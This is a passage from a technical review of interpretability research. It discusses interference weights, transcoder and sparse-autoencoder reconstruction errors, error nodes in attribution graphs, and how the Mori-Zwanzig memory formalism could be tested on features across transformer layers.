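*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applied the second definition to a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson replaced its 1,024 MLP neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a dictionary trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. They then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits (the model's scores for possible next tokens).

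The expanded model has 331,350,016 virtual weights. The direct path from inputs to logits accounts for 21 million of them, because it connects each of 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) to each of 4,096 logits. The same path takes only 2.4 million numbers when it runs through the 256-dimensional stream. Adding back the transcoder's error makes the expanded model reproduce the original exactly.

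The researchers scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much removing the weight changes the model's predicted probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,E\!\left[a^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

where $a$ is the activity of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

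A large weight can have little effect because of the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$. With an activity of 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with probability one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045, while a weight of 0.5 towards a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.026, nearly 6,000 times as much.

In one example, the model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN", so the correct next token is "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" along the direct path raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make the predictions worse, and nothing in the data would have made it large if training had set each virtual weight separately. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

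The model completes the word correctly because several paths contribute to each score. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". Only "E" scores fairly well on all three, so it has the highest total. Interference along one path does little damage if the other paths give the wrong token a low score.

Across the whole model, nearly all of the most effective weights are helpful. In each group of weights, the most effective helpful one is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights are a mix of helpful and harmful ones. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm was about 8% of the total help.

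The researchers then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats (natural-log units) per token. An increase of 0.01 nats means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 1%.

| Virtual weights removed | Number remaining | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats (under 0.1 in the paper's text) |

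Removing the smallest weights instead gave much worse results. The model with 50 million weights is still 17 times as large as the original. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original number of parameters, sharply reduced performance.

A better way of choosing weights would probably not solve this problem. In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or 45 million. These estimates come from removing weights one at a time, so removing millions together could have a different effect.

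### What this means for a sparse, closed description

The full set of virtual weights, together with the transcoder's error, predicts the model's output exactly, but it is far too large to read. Removing the ineffective weights makes the set considerably smaller and slightly less accurate, but still leaves tens of millions of connections for a very small model. Many of the remaining weights are useful, so interference is only part of the reason the set is so large.

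The researchers mainly blame the choice of tokens and features as the units of description. A rule such as "tokens that end words come before tokens that begin them" needs a huge number of token-to-token weights, but it would need only a few if the description had one unit for word endings and another for word beginnings. Some of the transcoder's features also had several unrelated meanings. A better set of units might allow a short description, but no one has yet found such a set for this model.

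As with the sparse rules discussed earlier, removing virtual weights between tracked features makes the rule wrong but leaves no variable unresolved. Although the combined effect of millions of removed weights may look like noise, the features' current values are enough to correct it. This is also an inference.

A one-layer model can't show how these errors accumulate with depth, because an interference weight affects the logits either directly or through one attention layer and one MLP. In a deeper network, later layers could remove the error with a threshold, amplify it, or return it to the feature it came from. If removing 70% of the virtual weights added 0.01 nats of error in each of 96 layers, and these errors simply added up, the total would be about 1 nat, a large loss of accuracy. Correction between layers would reduce the total, and repeated errors of the same sign could increase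 it. The one-layer model also can't show whether interference carries memory from layer to layer, since that requires features from at least two earlier layers.

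## What do feature-level models of trained networks leave out?

Researchers replace parts of a trained network with dictionaries of features and keep what the dictionaries miss as a separate error term. This error is the closest measurable counterpart to the unresolved part of a flow.

### What each kind of dictionary replaces

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a network, which shows which features are present but not how the network computed them.

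A transcoder replaces the computation of an MLP. Each of its features responds to a pattern in the residual stream and writes a fixed direction back to it. Researchers can then connect features in different layers without going through the MLP's neurons.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let $r_\ell$ be the residual stream that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads, and $y_\ell$ the MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature strengths $a_\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat y_\ell$ as

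$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(U_\ell\,r_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D_{k\to\ell}\,a_k.$$

The matrix $U_\ell$ is the encoder, and $D_{k\to\ell}$ is the decoder from features in layer $k$ to the output of layer $\ell$. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Unlike a ReLU with a negative bias, it doesn't weaken the signals that pass. Training minimises

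$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y_\ell - y_\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert D_i\rVert\,a_i\big),$$

where $D_i$ contains all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The first sum penalises inaccurate predictions and the second penalises active features.

The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a version with 30 million features and 235 active had an error of 21.7%. Cross-layer transcoders for image classifiers typically explain 89% to 95% of the variance, according to *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026). In one such classifier, reconstruction was almost perfect in the first and last layers and least accurate in the middle.

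### Error nodes

The error in layer $\ell$ is $e_\ell = y_\ell - \hat y_\ell$. To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original network on it, record this error at every layer and token position, and add it back to the transcoder's output. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from the others, and the factors that normalise the residual stream. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the match fails without the added errors.

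Researchers draw the computation as a graph in which features, tokens, errors and outputs are nodes. An error node influences later features but has no inputs, so researchers can't trace a cause back past it. On one prompt, a request in scrambled capitals for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but not what had activated them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports more generally that sparse autoencoders often have larger errors on inputs unlike their training data.

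With frozen attention, the graph omits why the network attends to one word rather than another. The error nodes don't supply the reason, since they correct only the MLP outputs. For example, suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The network predicts "Sally" because it attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows that information came from "Sally" but not why the network attended to that word.

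Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for two sets of 10 million features on the 18-layer model:

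| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 steps | 3.7 steps |

Completeness hardly differs, so the better replacement score probably comes from shorter paths. As Shi and colleagues suggest, shorter paths have fewer chances to reach an error node. A rough calculation supports this. If 80% of the influence remains after each step, about 60% remains after an average path of 2.3 steps ($0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$). With per-layer transcoders, 78% remains after each step and the average path is 3.7 steps, which leaves about 40% ($0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$). Both results are close to the reported scores.

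### Are cross-layer decoders memory terms?

With the error added back, each MLP output has three parts, which we can set beside the discrete Mori-Zwanzig equation:

$$y_\ell = \underbrace{D_{\ell\to\ell}\,a_\ell}_{\text{same layer}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k<\ell} D_{k\to\ell}\,a_k}_{\text{earlier layers}} + \underbrace{e_\ell}_{\text{error node}}$$

$$g_{t+1} = \underbrace{\Omega_0\,g_t}_{\text{Markov term}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k\ge1}\Omega_k\,g_{t-k}}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{W_t}_{\text{noise}}$$

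Features in the same layer correspond to the Markov term, features from earlier layers to the memory term, and the error node to the noise term. The decoders have separate indices for the source and target layers, which memory weights also need when the update rule changes at every step. This comparison is an inference, since no source appears to make it, and it fails in several ways.

The Mori-Zwanzig equation gives the next values of the resolved variables, whereas the transcoder's equation gives an MLP output. To get the next layer's features, one has to add this output to the residual stream, apply attention, and encode the result. Earlier features can influence later ones directly through the residual stream, even in a per-layer transcoder. The cross-layer decoders are therefore not the only way earlier features affect later ones, and they may not be the main way.

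The fitting procedure also differs. Training adjusts all the decoders that write to a layer together, much like a regression on present and past values at once, whereas Mori's projection fits the present values first. The regression weights therefore don't directly give the memory kernel. In the earlier two-variable example with $d = 0.5$, a joint regression on the last two values of $x$ gives weights of 1.4 and −0.47, while the Mori-Zwanzig weights are 0.9, −0.02, −0.01 and so on.

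The sparsity penalty causes a further problem. If training minimised only the squared error, the decoders would settle where the average of $a_i e_\ell$ is zero for every feature $i$ that writes to layer $\ell$. The error would then have no linear relationship with any of those features that a better decoder could exploit. With the penalty, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$E[a_i\,e_\ell] = \frac{\lambda c}{2}\,E\!\left[a_i\big(1-\tanh^2(c\lVert D_i\rVert a_i)\big)\right]\frac{D_{i\to\ell}}{\lVert D_i\rVert}.$$

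The right-hand side is a positive multiple of the feature's own decoder vector. The transcoder therefore writes too little of each active feature, and the shortfall goes into the error node. The effect is small for strongly active features because tanh levels off. But orthogonal noise must be uncorrelated with the initial resolved variables, and this training does not enforce that.

Some of the apparent memory also comes from skipping steps. When the model completed an analogy between capitals and countries, the per-layer transcoder showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1 that write to many later layers. Ameisen and colleagues note that such chains may be real, because the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models and a network must keep amplifying old information to preserve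 it. If so, the long-range decoder skips intermediate steps that the per-layer transcoder would show, and the amount of memory would depend on which of the two equally large dictionaries the researcher chose.

### What happens when a feature changes

In the two-variable example, changing the starting value of $x$ while keeping $y_0$ fixed does not change the noise, because the memory term already includes the hidden variable's response. We can ask whether error nodes behave the same way.

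Feature-level models that hold a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error fixed leave out how that error responds to interventions. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests predictions of how interventions change a model's output scores. Predictions that used the exact new feature strengths but kept the old reconstruction error were still wrong by 0.269 logits on average. Predictions that also used the new error were exact apart from rounding, so the error had responded to the intervention. A Mori-Zwanzig description of a linear system would put that response in the Markov or memory term.

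The local replacement model keeps its error nodes constant when it predicts the effects of a change. Ameisen and colleagues found that, one layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. The largest dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects. The fixed errors are one possible cause of the discrepancies. Another is the frozen normalisation, which the researchers suspect distorts the size of the effects.

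A dictionary can mislead even with zero reconstruction error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this with activations that vary only along one direction $v$. Given a perpendicular direction $u$ and an angle $\theta$, we can use two latents with directions $\cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u$ and $\cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u$. Giving each a strength of $a/(2\cos\theta)$ reconstructs $av$ exactly for any positive $a$, because the parts along $u$ cancel. Removing one latent leaves an error of $\tfrac12 a\tan\theta$ along $u$, which at 80 degrees is 2.8 times the length of the original activation. Every angle fits the data equally well, so we can't use reconstruction error to determine which one matches the network.

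Results on trained language models also depend heavily on the dictionary. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applied one steering procedure to several publicly available cross-layer transcoders. Steering gave the intended word a probability of 0.48 to 0.85 with some transcoders and never more than 0.000005 with others. The size of the effect varied with the transcoder rather than the language model.

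### How much of the error is predictable?

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) is the most detailed study of this remainder. "Dark matter" means the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. The researchers collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They used 150,000 to fit linear predictors of the reconstruction error from the original activation, and tested the predictors on the rest. They repeated this for hundreds of autoencoders on three language models.

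The squared length of the error was highly predictable, with an $R^2$ (fraction of variance explained) of 0.70 to 0.95. The average $R^2$ over the error vector's coordinates ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and was lower for wider dictionaries. The paper summarises this as about half of the error being predictable. Shi and colleagues caution that the average over coordinates isn't the same as the fraction of total variance explained. If a prediction explains all of a coordinate with variance 1 and none of a coordinate with variance 9, the average is 0.5 but the fraction of the total is 0.1.

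Large dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones. The error therefore has considerable structure, and a model that replaced it with independent random numbers would get both its size and direction wrong.

But these regressions don't directly rule out that the error is noise in the Mori-Zwanzig sense. They predict the error from the full activation, which determines it exactly. Orthogonal noise only has to be uncorrelated with the resolved variables, which here are the latents.

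Engels and colleagues predicted the dictionary error in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from dictionary reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer, such as the residual stream one layer earlier. These reconstructions explained 6% to 10% of the total error, so earlier features carry some information about what the present dictionary misses. The result suggests memory but doesn't establish it, because the regressions did not include the present latents, which might have supplied the same information.

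### Are the errors unusually harmful?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing a model's activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a completely random direction. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological. According to Engels and colleagues, two later studies involving Stefan Heimersheim found that this gap disappeared when they instead moved the activation along the difference between two real activations.

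A likely explanation is that the network hardly uses most random directions, so changes along them have little effect. Reconstruction errors lie in directions the network does use, and they do some harm, though no more than other changes in such directions.

Engels and colleagues split the error into the linearly predictable part and the rest, and found that each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. This holds on average, but particular components can matter much more or less. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that exchanged parts of two concepts' vectors. Exchanging a component with only 6% to 7% of the variance brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while exchanging the remainder did so in 5%. For a similar reason, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that two dictionaries with equal reconstruction error can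 preserve different information for later layers to use.

The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. Samuel Marks and colleagues built graphs from sparse autoencoders and removed the graphs' error nodes. According to Shi and colleagues, removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This makes sense because an MLP error affects only what one layer adds, whereas an error in the residual stream can also erase what earlier layers added.

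### What happens when several layers are replaced at once

If every layer has its own transcoder and the errors are not added back, each layer receives input that contains the errors of earlier layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured the effect on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Transcoders trained one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats when they replaced a single MLP. Replacing all four MLPs raised it by 0.56 to 0.99 nats, which reduces the typical probability of the correct token by 43% to 63%.

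Four times the single-layer figures is 0.52 to 0.76 nats, and the measured total is only slightly larger. For small errors, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so four independent errors of equal size would raise the loss four times as much as one. Four identical errors would raise it 16 times as much, by 2.1 to 3.0 nats. The measured increase is much closer to the independent case. This is an inference from ranges for one small model, and later layers may also have damped or amplified the errors.

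Bushnaq and colleagues instead trained all the transcoders together, in two ways. In one, every transcoder took the original network's stream as input. In the other, each took a stream that included the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the rise in loss in nats. For cases where training and testing matched, only the best results are available.

| Method | Tested on the original stream | Tested on a stream with earlier errors |
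|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on a stream with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A closed description has to run on its own output, as in the right-hand column. Transcoders trained for this do fairly well but fail on the original stream. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to imitate the MLPs and also to compensate for the errors of earlier transcoders. Their features then partly describe the replacement model's mistakes, much as a turbulence model's constants can compensate for the errors of a particular grid.

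Bushnaq and colleagues propose parameter decomposition, which splits the network's weight matrices into simple pieces and keeps only the few that matter on each input. The pieces use the network's original nonlinear functions, which may explain why the results hardly depend on the test. But the omitted pieces still matter in some combinations. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to include or partly include them, the output stayed somewhat similar after 20 search steps but broke down completely by 160.

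Tests on other models give mixed results. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the top token of a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's 98.7% of the time on a narrow set of prompts. This isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 50% for the 18-layer model, which came from more varied text and excluded the easiest tokens. For image generation, *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs and warns that small errors can compound over 16 layers and four rounds of processing into a visibly different picture.

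### Where the error comes from

Wider dictionaries have smaller errors, but the improvement slows down. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained fraction of the variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317},$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. The formula gives 0.31 for 16,000 latents and 0.22 for a million. Halving the second term takes about nine times as many latents, and the first term never shrinks. This floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation from a curve, so it isn't proof that a better method couldn't go lower.

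Engels and colleagues explain the error as a sum of features missing from the dictionary, dense structure that no short list of features can represent, and errors that the autoencoder introduces. Shi and colleagues discuss several more specific causes, and a wider dictionary should affect them differently.

| Possible cause | Effect of more latents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rare features | The error shrinks | The linearly predictable error falls with width |
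| Dense structure | The error hardly changes | Dictionaries improve very slowly on random Gaussian data |
| Curved features | The error shrinks, but at the cost of many latents | Some models represent days and months on a circle |
| Shrinkage of feature strengths | Little change | Reconstructions are about 10% too short |
| Interference between overlapping latents | Unclear | A better encoder helps only slightly |

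Feature-level models probably leave out some rare features, since dictionaries recover common features better than rare ones in tests on artificial data. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the linearly predictable part of the error fell as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. They suspect that the autoencoder introduces most of the constant part. Dictionaries trained on the constant part also reconstructed it less well than those trained on the predictable part, and found features that were slightly harder to interpret, which suggests that the constant part contains fewer missing features.

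The evidence for dense structure comes from a comparison by Leo Gao and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues report. Doubling the number of latents reduced the error on the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, by about 16%, ignoring the error floor. On Gaussian data of the same dimension, it reduced the error by only 3%. If part of an activation resembles Gaussian noise, even a huge dictionary will leave most of that part unexplained.

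Curvature alone doesn't produce an error floor. Suppose a feature moves around a circle, and a dictionary covers the circle with evenly spaced directions and uses only the nearest one each time. Seven directions leave 6.4% of the squared length unexplained, and seventy leave 0.07%. Adding directions keeps reducing the error, but the larger dictionary uses seventy latents to describe one simple feature.

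Shrinkage accounts for little of the total error. If every reconstruction pointed in the correct direction but had only 90% of the correct length, the squared error would be just 1% of the activation's squared length. A short reconstruction also isn't clear evidence of shrinkage, because a dictionary that exactly captures 81% of the squared length and misses a perpendicular part gives a reconstruction that is 10% too short. Engels and colleagues also found that the predictable error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, whereas pure shrinkage would give 1.

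Interference between overlapping directions can add to the error by making the encoder misjudge their strengths. Engels and colleagues tested for this by keeping the dictionary's directions and searching for better strengths on each input. This lowered the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the constant part almost unchanged. Wrong strengths therefore seem to be a minor cause, though the search was approximate and could have missed better solutions. It also couldn't correct wrong directions.

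The lower bound on overlaps does not by itself explain the floor, although both describe an error that remains however well one chooses the directions. The bound limits how accurately linear readouts can recover the strengths of the features, while the floor measures how well a nonlinear autoencoder rebuilds the activation. For example, the overlaps of the three directions at 120 degrees attain the bound exactly, and their simple readouts interfere. But any vector in the plane is a combination of two of these directions with nonnegative strengths, so the reconstruction error can be zero even when the strengths are wrong.

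The two results also involve different quantities. The bound depends on how many features the network has compared with the layer's dimensions, and both numbers are fixed once training ends. The floor appears as the number of latents in the dictionary increases. Shi and colleagues point out that connecting the two would require a separate argument about nonlinear recovery, which no one has yet supplied.

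## Can memory terms be measured in a trained network?

Cross-layer transcoders can't show whether features in earlier layers carry information that the current layer's features lack, because the transcoders' long-range weights depend on how the researcher trained the dictionary. A regression could test this more directly by predicting the next layer's features from the current ones, with and without the earlier ones. If including the earlier features improves the predictions, the current features are not a closed description. No published study appears to have run this test on sparse features, although there is a theory of memory between layers.

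### A theory of memory between layers

In *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, Daniele Venturi and Xiantao Li treat each layer as a time step:

$$X_{n+1} = F_n(X_n) + \xi_n.$$

Here $X_n$ contains the outputs of the neurons in layer $n$, $F_n$ is the function that the next layer computes, and $\xi_n$ is random noise added at each layer. Setting this noise to zero gives an ordinary network.

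The theory mostly works backwards from the output. Let $u$ be the final output as a function of the last layer's neurons, and define

$$q_n(x) = E\big[u(X_L)\mid X_{L-n} = x\big].$$

The function $q_n(x)$ is the average output of an $L$-layer network when the neurons $n$ layers before the end have the values $x$. A linear operator $G_n$ extends this function back by one layer, so $q_{n+1} = G_nq_n$. The last function, $q_L$, gives the output as a function of the network's input. A second operator carries the probability distribution of the neurons' values forwards by an equation of the same form.

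The projection $P_n$ keeps the part of $q_n$ that is a combination of a few chosen functions. If these are a constant and the value of each neuron, $P_nq_n$ is the best linear approximation to everything the remaining layers do. With $Q_n = 1 - P_n$, the Mori-Zwanzig equation becomes

$$q_{n+1} = \underbrace{G_nP_nq_n}_{\text{Markov term}} + \underbrace{G_n\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}\Phi_{n,m}P_mq_m}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{G_n\Phi_{n,0}Q_0q_0}_{\text{noise}}, \qquad \Phi_{n,m} = Q_nG_{n-1}\cdots Q_{m+1}G_m.$$

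The noise term, which is separate from the added noise $\xi_n$, vanishes if the output is linear in the last layer's neurons, because the projection then keeps all of $q_0$. In a two-layer network of this kind, the memory term is the error from replacing the last layer's nonlinear function with a linear one.

A memory contribution gains a factor of the form $QG$ for every layer it spans. If each factor multiplies the squared size of any function by at most $\kappa < 1$, the squared size of the operator $\Phi_{n,0}$ is at most $\kappa^n$. For $\kappa = ½$, this bound is about a thousandth after ten layers.

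Venturi and Li prove that enough added noise guarantees this for any weights, since averaging over the noise smooths out the details of $q_n$. If the noise is uniform between $-b$ and $b$, their condition for very wide layers requires $b$ to be about 0.5 at the first layer, 1.5 at the second and 9.5 at the tenth. The neurons' signals only range from −1 to 1, so noise of this size would overwhelm them. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so memory may fade with much less noise.

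Small weights also reduce the memory, because these neurons' tanh activation function is almost linear near zero. In a noiseless example with 20 neurons per layer, limiting the second layer's weights to 0.1 left a nonlinear remainder 0.00075 times the size of $q_0$. Ordinary training doesn't limit weights this way, so it doesn't guarantee a small memory term.

Memory means something different in Venturi and Li's theory than in a feature-level description. In their theory, a deep network without memory is essentially equivalent to a network with one hidden layer. A feature-level description could be memoryless at any depth, because the rule that maps current features to the next ones may be nonlinear. The theory doesn't cover sparse features or trained language models, and Venturi and Li leave open how to approximate the memory and noise terms well.

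### When past values help without hidden variables

Later work combining the Mori-Zwanzig formalism with neural networks mostly uses the networks to model physical systems. Freitas and colleagues do this for particles in turbulence, and *On the Benefits of Memory for Modeling Time-Dependent PDEs* (2024) does it for partly observed systems more generally.

The closest work on neural networks replaces layers with linear operators. *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator* (2024) replaces a network's intermediate layers with a matrix and uses no memory terms. Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024) used past values in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*. They inserted ten extra layers into a small classifier of handwritten digits, trained these layers to leave the output almost unchanged, and treated them as time steps.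 They then replaced one of the original layers with a linear prediction from the preceding steps.

| Layer replaced | Accuracy using one step | Accuracy using ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 66.7% | 92.0% |
| Last hidden layer | 28.2% | 95.8% |

The original network's accuracy was 97.2%. Past values helped because Aswani and colleagues used a linear rule to predict a nonlinear network. Hidden variables can't explain the improvement, because they recorded every neuron, so the present values determined the next ones exactly.

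The same effect can occur with a single number. Suppose it starts at 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the first layer squares it, and the second takes the square root. The middle value determines the final one, but the best linear prediction from it explains only 92% of the variance. Adding the starting value as a predictor raises this to 100%, although it contains no information that the middle value lacks. A test for memory therefore has to include nonlinear predictors.

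### A proposed test on features

The following test is a proposal. Let $z_\ell$ be the list of feature readouts at layer $\ell$, and predict the next layer's readouts by

$$\hat z_{\ell+1} = c_\ell + A_{\ell,0}\,z_\ell + A_{\ell,1}\,z_{\ell-1} + \dots + A_{\ell,K}\,z_{\ell-K}.$$

1. Fit the constant $c_\ell$ and the matrix $A_{\ell,0}$ on many inputs, using only the present layer, and measure the error on inputs held out from the fit.
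2. Add one earlier layer, then more, and record how much the held-out error falls.
3. Check whether the features, or nonlinear functions of them, can predict the leftover $z_{\ell+1} - \hat z_{\ell+1}$.
4. Repeat the comparison with small neural networks as predictors.

Regression is a reasonable way to measure memory terms in a trained network. *Reduced-Order Models for Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes a rigorous link between the Mori-Zwanzig equation and layered regression models that climate scientists had developed separately. A reasonable first step is to add one earlier layer to the regression, since *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* reports that a single memory term was enough in a study of how two insulin molecules separate.

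In *Data-Driven Mori-Zwanzig*, Woodward, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison on a physical system. They predicted the readings of 20 simulated pressure sensors on a cone moving at six times the speed of sound, and scored the predictions on held-out data. Memory terms most improved predictions of the pressures' statistical distribution over a longer period, while delay embedding helped more with predicting the exact pressures over a shorter one. Using both worked best, and neural-network predictors beat linear ones. Because the benefit of memory can depend on the score, researchers should choose the score before running the test.

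Each layer needs its own matrices, because a rule fitted to all layers at once would mix different operations, and earlier features might then seem useful only because they help identify the layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that values in the residual stream change fairly continuously from layer to layer but grow denser with depth. A shorter account of the study, *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), reports that the stream's response to a disturbance varies with the layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fitted linear maps from a shallow model's stream to a deeper model's and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best.

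Because of this continuity, copying $z_\ell$ forward may already predict much of $z_{\ell+1}$, so the informative number to report is the reduction in the error left by this copying.

Held-out data are essential because adding an earlier layer to the fit reduces the training error even if that layer is irrelevant. With 16,000 latents per layer, each extra layer adds 16,000 weights per predicted feature, which would reduce the training error by about 1.6% in a fit to a million tokens.

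The leftover also needs to be checked on held-out data, because least squares makes it uncorrelated with the predictors in the training data, whatever the network does. A correlation with the predictors on held-out data would indicate a poor fit. If nonlinear functions of the features could predict the leftover, that would show that a linear rule is inadequate. Lin and colleagues used the fluctuation-dissipation relation as a demanding check, but it is not available here because a rule that changes with depth violates stationarity.

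A researcher could first test the code on a system whose memory kernel is known. Wang and colleagues derive the kernel for any partly observed linear system as $A_{12}e^{sA_{22}}A_{21}$, where $A_{21}$ is the effect of the resolved variables on the hidden ones, $A_{22}$ describes how the hidden ones evolve, and $A_{12}$ is their effect on the resolved ones. For a frictionless oscillator of frequency $\omega$ in which only the position is resolved, the kernel is $-\omega^2$ at every lag $s$, so code that returns a fading kernel has a mistake in it.

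### How a poor dictionary can imitate memory

Lin and colleagues restrict their method to noiseless observations of deterministic systems. Dictionary readouts contain errors, which can make even a memoryless process appear to have memory.

Suppose a feature's true strength has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 from one layer to the next, and that only its present strength matters for the next one. The dictionary reads it with an independent error of variance 0.25 at each layer. The readings then have a variance of 1.25, a covariance of 0.9 between neighbouring layers, and a covariance of 0.81 across two layers. The best weights $a$ for the newer reading and $b$ for the older one satisfy

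$$1.25\,a + 0.9\,b = 0.9, \qquad 0.9\,a + 1.25\,b = 0.81,$$

which gives $a = 0.53$ and $b = 0.27$. The older reading has half the weight of the newer one, although the true process has no memory. It helps because two imperfect readings locate the present strength better than one.

| Variance of the reading error | Weight of newer reading | Weight of older reading | Fall in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
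| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| 0.0625 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.4% |

In the main example, Mori's projection, which fits the present reading first, would give a Markov weight of 0.72 and a first memory weight of 0.13. The readings do have memory, because the omitted reading error is a hidden variable. This memory can help with prediction, but it comes from the dictionary rather than the network.

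With an error variance of 0.25, a fifth of the variance in the readings is error. The largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary has a similar reconstruction error, although that figure is for errors in vectors, not individual strengths.

A real memory effect could be much smaller than the false one. In the earlier estimate, 160 omitted features in 4,096 dimensions returned about 4% of a change to the feature that caused it. If the error-free process had a weight of 0.04 on the older strength, including that strength in the prediction would lower the error by only about 0.16%, compared with 7.2% for the false memory. With exact readings, 10,000 independent inputs would be enough to detect the smaller effect, so the main obstacle is reading error rather than sample size.

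The false memory depends on how strongly the reading errors are correlated between layers. If that correlation is also 0.9, the weight on the older reading is exactly zero. Separately trained dictionaries are therefore especially likely to create false memory when their errors are unrelated from layer to layer.

One correction uses two dictionaries for each layer. If their errors are independent, the covariance between their readings of a feature equals its true variance, 1. Replacing 1.25 with 1 in the equations gives the correct weights, 0.9 and 0. But dictionaries probably share many errors, since Engels and colleagues found that large and small ones fail on the same tokens. The correction would then remove only part of the false memory.

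An intervention could provide separate evidence. The researcher changes a feature at layer $\ell-1$, runs the network to layer $\ell$, and restores the original latents there while keeping the new reconstruction error. The stream becomes $Dz_\ell + e'_\ell$, where $z_\ell$ comes from the original run and $e'_\ell$ from the changed one. If the features at layer $\ell+1$ still differ from the original run, the earlier change reached them through information missing from the latents. Independent reading errors would not produce this result, but a dictionary that consistently underestimates a feature would, because part of the change would remain in $e'_\ell$. The combined vector may also be unlike any the network normally produces.

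### Attention and layers that undo each other

The residual stream at a single token position does not fully determine its own value after the next transformer layer, because attention brings in information from other positions. Features from earlier layers at the same position may help predict that information, for example if an earlier attention head read from the same distant word. This would be memory caused by not tracking the other positions, and it could arise even if no features overlap.

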